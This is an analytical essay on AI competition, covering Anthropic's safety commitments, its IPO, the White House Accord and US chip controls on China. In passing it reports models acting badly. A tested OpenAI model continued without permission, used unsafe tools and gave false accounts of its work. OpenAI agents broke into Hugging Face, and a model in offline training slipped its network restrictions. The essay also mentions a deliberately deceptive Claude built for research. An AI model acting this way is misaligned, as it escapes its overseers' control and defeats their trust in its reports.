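Anthropic's founders had two reasons for building frontier models. One was research, since weaker models may not show the problems that safety methods have to solve. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes an Anthropic team building a deceptive version of Claude to see which training techniques would remove the deception. The other was influence, through a "race to the top". As Dubach's *Two Anthropics* explains this idea, a company at the frontier can hire the best safety researchers,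 publish its practices and gain credibility with policymakers, and rivals will copy those practices when they see them succeed.

At first Anthropic tried not to speed up the race. It trained the first version of Claude in 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. But rumours that Anthropic was building a chatbot contributed to OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT quickly, according to a 2023 article by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel in The Atlantic. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between it and other public models had narrowed. Anthropic's restraint had not reassured OpenAI, which was reacting to Anthropic's capabilities. OpenAI might have hurried anyway, since it also expected competition from larger companies.

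Anthropic held back another model in April 2026, when it was in a stronger position. It limited Mythos Preview to selected partners because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public, a model of the same class with extra safeguards. Stavros Gadinis, a specialist in corporate governance, points out in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* that Anthropic delayed Mythos "at a moment when they felt they were leading the pack".

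This is direct evidence for the restraint prediction, though the delay lasted less than three months. A company that had fallen behind would find the same delay harder to accept. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter.

### How safety frameworks spread and weakened

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as substantial help with making biological weapons. Anthropic promised not to train or release models beyond a threshold until it had the matching safeguards. It might therefore have had to pause while competitors continued, as Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) explains. Other developers soon published similar frameworks, and some promises later became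 weaker.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a draft Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes a framework, and 16 companies promise at a summit in Seoul to publish their own |
| October 2024 | Anthropic reserves the right to lower its safeguards if a rival reaches a dangerous capability without equivalent ones |
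| February 2025 | Meta publishes a framework and xAI publishes a draft |
| April 2025 | OpenAI reserves a similar right in case a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its commitment to pause alone |

Most large developers would probably have published a safety policy without Anthropic's example, though perhaps later and with less detail about when they would stop. OpenAI published its policy within three months of Anthropic's and may have copied the idea, but there were other influences. METR had helped to develop the idea and was recommending it to other developers. The British government had also asked leading companies for their safety policies before its November 2023 summit, and OpenAI had announced in October that it was writing one.

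A published framework is also a poor guide to how a company behaves. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. Since the previous edition, Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. Both companies had the same example to follow, so something else must have affected their rankings more.

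Companies can also copy each other in weakening their commitments. OpenAI added its exception for reckless rivals six months after Anthropic did, although each company had its own reason to fear pausing alone. The index's reviewers describe a similar pattern in military work, with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversing earlier bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026.

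### Why OpenAI shelved a model

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model for long tasks with little supervision. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in tests the model sometimes continued without asking permission, used outside tools when doing so was unsafe, and gave false accounts of what it had done. It did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model for safety reasons.

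Supporters of the race to the top can reasonably cite this case. Anthropic had urged developers earlier that month to slow down, Altman had agreed, and OpenAI then gave up a launch.

But OpenAI had its own reasons. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. On 20 September another of its models that was supposed to be training offline found a gap in its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run. It then suspended some work with its most powerful models. A faulty release so soon afterwards could have done lasting damage to the company.

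Customers also have little use for an agent that lies about its work. The safety-performance trade-off was weak in this case, perhaps even reversed, so OpenAI would probably have made the same decision if Anthropic had never existed. OpenAI also stayed in the race. It planned to keep refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

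### What investors and suppliers expect

Anthropic's early money came largely from people connected with the AI safety movement. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led its first large investment round in 2021, and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried led the next. By 2023 Anthropic had to appeal to a wider group, and it told potential investors that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch, according to a pitch document obtained by TechCrunch. Believing this would make investors want Anthropic to move fast and give its competitors more reason to race.

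In November 2026 Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering in history. Jasmine Sun, quoted in The Week's *Anthropic* (2026), expects the company to spend the money on compute so that it can beat its rivals to *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build their own successors.

Public shareholders have no say in how Anthropic is run, as the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) points out. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body meant to protect the company's mission, can appoint four of the company's seven directors. But the seven founders could dissolve the trust with the support of a majority of voting shareholders. Founders and employees also own shares that would lose value if a safety delay disappointed the market. NPR puts the employees' combined holdings at about $232 billion.

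Compute contracts may create more pressure than shareholders do. Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, and it has to pay even if business slows. Yeni Şafak equates this to nearly 13 years of revenue at the rate of early 2026. At the higher rate of the third quarter, it is closer to six years, but the company still needs to keep producing better models to earn the money.

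A transfer of compute on these terms therefore leaves the favoured actor with a debt as well as a lead. Anthropic could afford some delay for now, since it has about $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

Some of this money would have gone to other developers if Anthropic had never existed. Google and Amazon, two of its largest investors, were building their own AI models. But they might not have bought as much compute for themselves, and the industry would have had one fewer leading company. In the models of crowded races, fewer competitors are associated with less danger.

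### The end of the promise to pause alone

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause alone if its safeguards were not ready. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that such commitments no longer made sense if "competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argued that pausing alone would leave the frontier to the developers with the weakest protections. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that GovAI, a research organisation, largely agreed. GovAI noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard, and thought an honest limit was better than a promise that no longer had any effect.

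But Anthropic had made the promise for exactly this situation, since a company needs no special commitment to pause when its rivals are also pausing. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments again. GovAI also warned that the change could spread, because many companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

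Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month, said that the team constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most", according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026). Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, regards Anthropic's reputation for safety as a veneer that the company no longer needs.

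If Anthropic had kept its promise, it might never have had to pause. Pausing alone would probably have helped much less than a common rule, as in the three-company model described earlier. Anthropic's reasoning about the pause is therefore plausible, but it fits poorly with the reason for founding the company. If rivals follow Anthropic's example, a pause should have influenced them, and if they don't, Anthropic has a weaker case for racing in order to set an example.

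A narrower version of the race to the top avoids this problem. Rivals may copy precautions that are easy to adopt, such as testing models and publishing the results, but refuse to copy those that could make them lose the lead. The history of the frameworks fits this version well. If it is right, a responsible competitor can help spread good practice but can't slow a race by example.

### The dispute over whether Anthropic is safe

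On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories declare that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". They accuse it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. More than 1,000 people had signed within days, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86*.

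Most of the evidence about self-improvement comes from Anthropic. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. By September, Claude was reportedly making more than 90% of the company's code contributions. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve self-improvement. METR found that Anthropic's capabilities were improving at about twice their earlier rate, mainly because its researchers were using AI tools. Anthropic is therefore speeding up the frontier through its own work, whatever effect it has on other companies.

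Anthropic's lobbying record is more mixed. The Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York. In 2024 Anthropic did ask California's legislators to remove a provision from a bill that would have let the state act against a developer before any harm had occurred. After they amended the bill, Anthropic judged that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, while OpenAI opposed it. The governor vetoed the bill. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed the narrower law that replaced it, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks.

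Anthropic did not immediately comment on the statement, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). Elsewhere, a spokesperson defended the company's approach, telling Nolan that it wants to show that a developer can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. Amodei has argued that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast would be reckless.

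On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe. The company has also accepted some setbacks for its principles, including an ongoing legal battle with the White House, which demanded that it remove certain restrictions on the Defense Department's use of its models.

Anthropic usually compares itself with other developers, while its critics judge its conduct against its own warnings. It could be more careful than its rivals and still take risks that nobody should take. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed.

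If only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, a careful company can add more to the total risk than a reckless one. Suppose the careful company has a 60% chance of winning and an 8% chance of causing a disaster if it does. It then adds 4.8 percentage points to the total risk. A reckless company with a 10% chance of winning and a 30% chance of causing a disaster if it does adds 3 points.

But if the careful company disappeared, someone else would finish first. Total risk would fall only if the remaining companies were safer on average or the race slowed enough for all of them to take more care. The statement's signatories disagree on what should happen instead. They include campaigners for a pause, supporters of faster development and the co-founder of Hugging Face, which benefits from freely available models. Their agreement is better evidence that Anthropic has lost trust than that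 a different leader would make the world safer.

### Whether a careful company resists slowing down

By 2023 critics were arguing that a successful careful company would become an obstacle to slowing AI down. They reasoned that it needs investors and talented researchers, and may lose both if it insists that nobody should build more powerful systems until someone has proved them safe. It would therefore prefer rules that apply only after tests reveal a danger. In the critics' view, officials regard it as the responsible company, so its preference influences them and makes campaigners for stricter rules look extreme. Defenders replied that an industry-wide rule need not hurt the careful company, and that large companies in other industries have supported rules that slowed them down.

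Some later events favour the defenders. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies, 533 of them at Anthropic, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. Martin recounts in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that when Amodei called for pacing in September, the heads of three rival developers agreed within a day. A campaign group would probably not have got the same response so quickly.

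Martin nonetheless sees the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which none will slow down without assurance that the others won't take advantage. AI stocks fell after the call, a sign that slowing down might cost the companies money. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it would admit outside evaluators on its own but would adopt the rest of its pacing proposals only if the whole industry did. This condition is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise to take as long as necessary, unless he expects the necessary time to be short. Anthropic therefore seems to support slowing down only if its competitors do too, which requires little of it until a common rule exists.

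A company can also weaken opposition without lobbying. The Center for AI Safety argues that researchers avoid criticising Anthropic because its leaders built and fund most of the AI safety field, and that the founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares will increase this influence. The Center seems to exaggerate when it describes them as roughly the field's only funder, since other foundations also pay for such work. But the concern is reasonable, because a sponsor that relies on independent experts to judge the actor it favours needs to know who pays those experts.

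### What the White House Accord adds

If companies will slow down only together, a common rule could achieve what one company's example has not. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of protection that the companies agreed to create:

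- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator that checks them independently
- an independent committee of the board that receives the findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies met with the White House on 3 December and agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have its board committee review compliance by then.

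The Accord covers companies that Anthropic's example did not sway. xAI, which received a failing grade in the summer index, has now accepted the same four layers as the other signatories. DeepSeek and Mistral also failed, but they did not sign. The Accord may also reduce the competitive disadvantage of caution, because a company that pays for audits no longer has to worry that its American rivals are saving that money.

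The Accord has the weaknesses of a voluntary agreement. It creates no new legal requirements, and Trump described it as morally binding. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that he also called the approach self-policing. The Accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so a company could choose a lenient auditor and pass. The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, which might eventually close this gap.

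Even strict audits would not affect the race, because the Accord does not limit speed or set a threshold at which everyone must stop. The auditors report to each company's own board, so a company that slowed down still could not tell whether its rivals were secretly racing. Shared reports on the capabilities of unreleased models would help with this. A common threshold, with an auditor that all six companies accepted, could then restore the pause that Anthropic abandoned in February without any of them having to stop alone, though it would not bind developers in China.

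## The US lead over China and transfers to allied states

American developers could agree to slow down together and still fear that Chinese developers would overtake them. Dario Amodei argues that democracies can slow down by as much as they lead, so they should extend that lead as far as possible. The United States has restricted China's supply of advanced chips since 2022, and since 2025 it has promised large numbers of them to Gulf states. Both policies offer evidence about what a leader does with its lead, how a follower responds and how much influence a supplier gains.

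### The argument for widening the lead in order to slow down

Amodei's reasons for calling for pacing in September 2026 had little to do with China. AI was speeding up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet. He also thought extra time had become more useful, because researchers can now study many of the problems directly, while the models of 2023 were too weak to teach them much about dangerous AI. In his view, an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

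Competition from China limits how long democracies can slow AI development. Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at GovAI, quotes Amodei's warning that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. Amodei expects those projects to run the safety risks that American companies are trying to prevent. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his further warning that the projects could dominate democracies militarily even if they avoided a disaster.

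Suppose the US lead is seven months and Chinese developers continue at full speed. If American developers stop completely, they lose the lead after seven months. If they work at half speed, they lose it after 14 months, during which they make seven months' worth of progress. Either way, safety researchers gain seven extra months.

Amodei wants to lengthen the US lead over China. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports restrictions on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against model theft, and measures against distillation. The Greek outlet InfoCom reports that in November he also asked the United States to stop Chinese users from accessing data centres remotely.

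*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes domestic laws to control the pace of AI development. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and the government could block training if capabilities outpaced safeguards. Amodei still opposes a complete pause, partly because an authoritarian state might then build advanced AI first.

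Amodei wants a slowdown of one or two years, which would use up the whole US lead over China or exceed it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes his estimate that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. An agreement with China could provide the additional time. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that Amodei sets out four levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

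*The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024) by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued that every month of lead would matter for safety because a close race would force both sides to abandon caution. Later that year, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would scale up AI quickly, deny chips to its adversaries and share the benefits with countries that joined. The physicist Max Tegmark replied in *The Hopium Wars* that nobody knew how to control AGI, so the coalition would lose control of its AI before it could use its advantage. He wanted the United States and China to each set safety standards for their own companies instead.

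Amodei's 2026 proposal partly answers this objection, because democracies would now use some of their lead for safety. Tegmark's criticism still applies if they widen the lead and then choose not to use it that way.

### How far behind China is

Most recent estimates put Chinese developers between four and twelve months behind.

| Source | Estimated lead |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, a research group | About 7 months on average |
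| 80,000 Hours | About 6.5 months |
| AI Futures Project | 4 to 8 months |
| David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser | 6 to 9 months |
| Amodei | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |

Several of these estimates probably rely on the same tests, so they are less independent than they look. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* describes its figure as the time since American models achieved the scores the best Chinese models achieve now. Epoch compares models by their public release dates. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, adds about two months to the lead because its author thinks release dates understate it. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models private for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly.

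Some measures make the gap look much smaller. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, cites a Stanford report that puts the difference in performance between the top American and Chinese models at only 2.7%. Such a small difference can be consistent with a lead of several months, particularly on tests where the best models all score near the maximum.

The US lead also varies by skill. In ChinaTalk's view, Chinese developers are closest to the frontier in coding, where they have also learned most from American models. Coding matters more for safety than most skills, because an AI that can write software on its own can attack computers and help build its successor. A sponsor that relied on the average lead could therefore overestimate how much time it had.

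The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has separately estimated how far behind China would be if it could not follow American work. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, the institute estimates that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation shortens the lead by about 6.5 months, which leaves a gap close to the one that Epoch observes.

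The evidence on distillation is thin, so the 6.5-month figure could be far wrong. ChinaTalk suspects that the total benefit of following is somewhat larger, since a follower can also buy training data more cheaply a few months later, read published research and steal secrets. It compares this with *drafting* in cycling, in which a rider saves energy by staying behind the leader, out of the wind. Overall, it estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting.

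### Why slowing down may cost less of the lead than it seems

The calculation above assumes that China's speed doesn't depend on America's. This is wrong if drafting erases about half of a potential 13-month lead. A leader that slows down also gives its follower less to copy.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the current US lead over China at 4 to 8 months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped completely. Similarly, in Gan's model, a leader six months ahead can halt for 12 months.

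Limits on compute might also reduce a lead by less than their size suggests, because each further step in capability requires several times as much compute as the last. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if it produces a 13-month lead and every doubling adds the same amount, as assumed in the table, each adds about 3.25 months.

| American advantage in compute | Lead from compute alone |
|---|---|
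| 16 times | 13 months |
| 8 times | 9.75 months |
| 4 times | 6.5 months |
| 2 times | 3.25 months |

If American developers gave up half the compute they use to improve their models, they would gradually lose between a quarter and a half of their lead over China. The lead would fall from 6.5 months to 4.9 if drafting still removed half of it, or to 3.25 if drafting was still worth a fixed 6.5 months to China. ChinaTalk similarly concludes that limits on inputs would remove a large part of the American lead but probably not all of it.

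ChinaTalk is more optimistic about delaying releases. If American companies held each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would wait six months longer to learn from it. Their models would fall further behind, and the gap between the best American and Chinese systems might stay about the same or even grow. A release delay would also give testers more time before the public uses a model. But it is not pacing, because American capabilities would keep advancing in private, and it does nothing about a dangerous model inside the company.

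Longer secrecy could also make an agreement with China harder. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies can keep pacing only if neither can build up too large a lead before the other notices. AI Futures Project suggests avoiding this problem with a rule that a developer must wait some months, perhaps nine, after it finishes training a model before using it for AI research. The public would then probably get each model before its developer could use it to build another.

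Measures against distillation make delaying a release less useful, because a company that already can't copy a model loses little by waiting for it. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic thinks this has cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI's testers used to recover the hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in less than 1%. But customers can still see the code a model writes and the tools it uses, and resellers offer access to Claude through foreign addresses. In September 2026 Anthropic described a campaign by Alibaba that had collected 151 million exchanges, mostly to learn software engineering and long tasks.

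Slowing down could lengthen the US lead over China at the most dangerous stage. American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so AI Futures Project warns that China could steal a superhuman system soon after an American company built it. If the companies delayed that system and used the time to improve their security, China might end up further behind. This depends on security improving faster than Chinese capabilities, and nobody has shown that it would.

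In the same group's rough illustration, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if AI development proceeds at full speed and about 40% under strict risk limits that still keep the United States ahead of China. That is a large improvement, but 40% is still extraordinarily high, and an international agreement could provide years of extra time instead of months.

### Whether the lead has made anyone careful

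American companies have slowed some of their work since September. OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models that month (Parekh 2026, *AI: Pacing 2.0*). Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. It has also barred each new frontier model from research on later models for the first 14 days, except for safety work. Dozens of Anthropic's technical staff have moved to safety and security, and more than 100 others will follow, according to InfoCom.

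A six-week delay uses up about 12% of a 12-month lead and 23% of a six-month one. But the lead does not seem to have prompted the delays. In May, Anthropic hoped that stronger controls would secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and in November Amodei still put it at no more than 6 to 12 months. American companies had been ahead for years without slowing down. The danger grew in 2026, and the companies acted before they had the longer lead that was supposed to make restraint possible. I think they slowed down because they feared the technology, though their existing lead allowed them to do it.

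Competition at home may restrict American developers more than competition with China does. Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's waiting period is 14 days, and he asks Congress to require 60 to 90 days of all developers. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Denying chips to China does not reassure Anthropic about Google, and selling more chips to American companies could speed up the race among them. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company can spread good practices more effectively but also accelerates everyone else.

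AI leaders' public support for pacing is also weaker evidence of restraint than it looks. Altman, Musk and the head of Google DeepMind all backed Amodei's September call, but Musk added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would delay the release of the most powerful models but not their development.

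The US government has been less willing to use the country's lead as time to slow down. Within days of Amodei's September essay, President Trump dismissed fear of AI as a hoax and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought rules that would bankrupt them. He has argued that strict rules could slow American progress and let China close the gap. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks nothing else would matter if China took the lead, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would mean losing the American advantage.

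This position is coherent if the first country to develop advanced AI gains a permanent advantage. A country could then never recover a lost lead, while a company might still correct a safety problem before it became a disaster. But the position gives no reason to slow down as the lead grows. Sacks expressed the same attitude when he said the United States was six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts".

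Qian argues that a longer lead would not change such people's minds. On a trip to Washington, Qian heard from several people that stronger controls would make the United States more comfortable with pacing. Qian asked how far ahead would be far enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and the policies themselves suggest that a longer lead is always better.

Qian thinks the doubt comes more from anxiety than from the measured gap. People who hear that Chinese models are behind can point instead to China's engineers, electricity or data, and each new worry can become a reason to get further ahead before slowing down. Qian accepts that some of these advantages are real but doubts that they matter much during a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity cannot replace the advanced chips it lacks. Some prominent researchers have returned to China,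 but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

Qian's conversations are a small, informal sample. Still, the argument fits the government's behaviour better than Anthropic's, since Anthropic slowed down without waiting for a longer lead. Ordinary safety rules also seem to affect the race too little to explain the resistance. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1% to 2%, compared with an American compute advantage it put at tenfold.

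A government that sincerely wanted to use its lead for safety could say in advance how much of that lead it would give up. It might require developers to slow down by a set amount while independent tests showed a lead of at least six months, and relax the rule if the lead fell to three. AI Futures Project suggests, less precisely, that the United States should speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. Without a number, a sponsor of export controls cannot tell whether the controls have produced too small a lead or the government would not slow down however large the lead was.

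Some American politicians disagree with Trump. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes a bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. Its supporters want restraint regardless of the size of the US lead, so the bill is little evidence that a lead produces restraint.

### How long a lead in chips or models lasts

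The American advantage in chips seems more durable than the advantage in models. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei judged in a January 2026 essay that China was several years behind in making advanced chips in large numbers, and that the critical period for AI would probably fall within those years. Tokenfeed's *Anthropic warns Washington win the AI race or lose the ending* gives Anthropic's estimate that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, will have 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic has campaigned for export controls, so its figures need independent checking. If they are roughly right, Chinese production is growing but falling further behind.

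A trained model can lose its value much faster than chips do, because a competitor can distil it within months or steal it in a day. The United States therefore has a large lead in chips, which keeps giving it short-lived leads in models. If a sponsor protects only the chips, the favoured state may have much less time for safety than its computing power suggests.

The argument also depends on when AI becomes dangerous. Members of AI Futures Project give median dates between 2027 and 2030 for AI that can fully replace human programmers. If AI becomes dangerous early, China has little time to build a competitive chip industry. If it happens late, export controls could have strengthened that industry by then, leaving the United States with less influence when it most needs it.

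Bauschard questions whether there is a single lead to protect. The United States could have the best model while China has more robots in its factories and more AI in its cars, hospitals and government offices. A military advantage requires a specific capability that works outside tests, in large numbers, against an opponent's defences. Bauschard also warns that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it has little time left to respond, which might tempt it to sabotage American AI or act against Taiwan.

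### How China has responded to chip controls

In October 2022 the United States barred China from buying the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment needed to make them. It repeatedly tightened these rules but has since reopened part of the trade. The controls affected Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the chip ban was his company's problem and that money never had been. But China also adapted, though not all of the changes it made were responses to the controls.

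China's push for domestic chips began long before the US export controls of 2022. China set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, published a plan in 2017 to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and saw Huawei launch its first powerful AI training chip in 2019. The controls probably sped up this effort by turning Chinese AI companies into reliable customers for Chinese chips. In May 2024 the government started a third phase of the fund, worth about $47 billion. Some of that money would have gone to chips even without the controls, because China already wanted to depend less on foreign suppliers.

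Chip smuggling exists only because of the export controls. CNAS estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced a case against a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Even when smuggling is widespread, the controls still hinder China, because smuggled chips cost more and are harder to assemble into one large data centre. But legal sales figures understate China's supply.

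Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, is harder to attribute to chip export controls. A chip shortage makes distillation more valuable, but it takes so little compute that a company with plenty of chips would still have a reason to do it. Chinese developers would therefore not stop distilling if the controls ended, and they might spend their extra compute on both distillation and their own research.

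China has also responded to American policies by restricting exports of important minerals, and the timing shows which policies prompted the restrictions. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use, one day after the United States announced new chip controls. In April 2025 it restricted seven rare earths two days after President Trump announced large tariffs, so the chip controls do not explain that decision. It announced much wider limits in October, ten days after the United States extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China then suspended the October limits for a year, and the United States suspended the subsidiary rule for the same period, giving up part of its own effort to deny technology to China.

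Allowing sales again did not simply reverse these effects. In July 2025 the United States agreed to let Nvidia resume selling the H20, a weaker chip designed for China, but Chinese regulators questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it. In December Trump approved sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. In January 2026 Chinese customs officials reportedly told shipping agents that the H200 was not permitted, but Beijing later reportedly approved some purchases by large technology companies.

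Chinese companies wanted the chips, so this reluctance to buy them came from the government. It wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers, as it might have done even without export controls. But it had also learned from the controls that American supply could stop at any time. The Soviet withdrawal of nuclear aid to China had a similar effect.

So far, China has responded mainly by finding substitutes, evading US export controls and restricting its own exports. It has neither given up nor attacked American data centres. It is unclear whether the controls have made Chinese developers less careful. DeepSeek's failing safety grade is weak evidence that they have, because Mistral and xAI also failed and nobody denies them chips. A fair test would need to compare Chinese companies' safety work before and after 2022, but most of them had barely begun to build advanced models then.

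### Why China distrusts American pacing

Chinese officials also worry about AI. In 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks at the British government's summit. In 2024 President Xi agreed with President Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and a Chinese safety framework published that year discussed the danger of people losing control of AI. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. These actions are some evidence that China cares about the shared risk of disaster, though they do not show that it would accept a slowdown.

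China's response to Amodei's proposal was nonetheless hostile. Qi, writing in the state-run Global Times, argues that American calls to slow down and American opposition to a moratorium both serve to preserve American dominance. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications expert quoted in the article, predicts that no company will slow down, because each wants the others to stop while it continues. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson responded to the same debate by criticising fear-mongering and confrontation.

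The Global Times promotes the Chinese government's position to foreign readers, so its article is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately believe. But a Chinese official can reasonably ask whether the purpose of Amodei's proposal is to make AI safer or to keep China behind. He asks the United States to slow down, further restrict China's access to chips, and then seek an agreement with China. As the New Indian Express column notes, his September essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

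The difficulty of verification makes this worse. China cannot easily check an American promise to pace AI development, because a data centre training a new model looks much the same from outside as one answering users' questions. But China can see the chip controls immediately, so it sees the part of the policy that looks hostile and little of the part that would reassure it.

The column uses the model from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to argue that a follower stops racing when it fears a catastrophe more, and that taking away its chips does not make it stop. The model supports this only in part. Suppose a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe victory is good. With a capability gap of 0.1, both states can pause if they trust each other, and both race if they don't. With a gap of 0.3, the leader pauses and the follower races.

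Widening the gap makes a catastrophe much less likely if the two states would otherwise have raced, but it creates a new risk if they would have paused together. A wider lead therefore protects against the effects of distrust, but is a mistake when an agreement is within reach. The model leaves out any hostility the controls themselves create, which would make trust harder to establish whatever the size of the gap.

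Amodei can reply that China has little reason to negotiate unless it is behind, and that lifting the controls before a deal would give away the advantage that makes one attractive. The AI Futures games gave this argument some support. But in a bargain the United States would also have to give something up. If the controls remain at every level of agreement, a deal would make China safer but would not end the policy it most resents.

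### Chip sales to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The United States has also strengthened partners. A Biden administration rule would have limited exports of AI chips to most countries, including the Gulf states, from May 2025. The Trump administration withdrew the rule days before it was due to take effect and began negotiating with individual governments.

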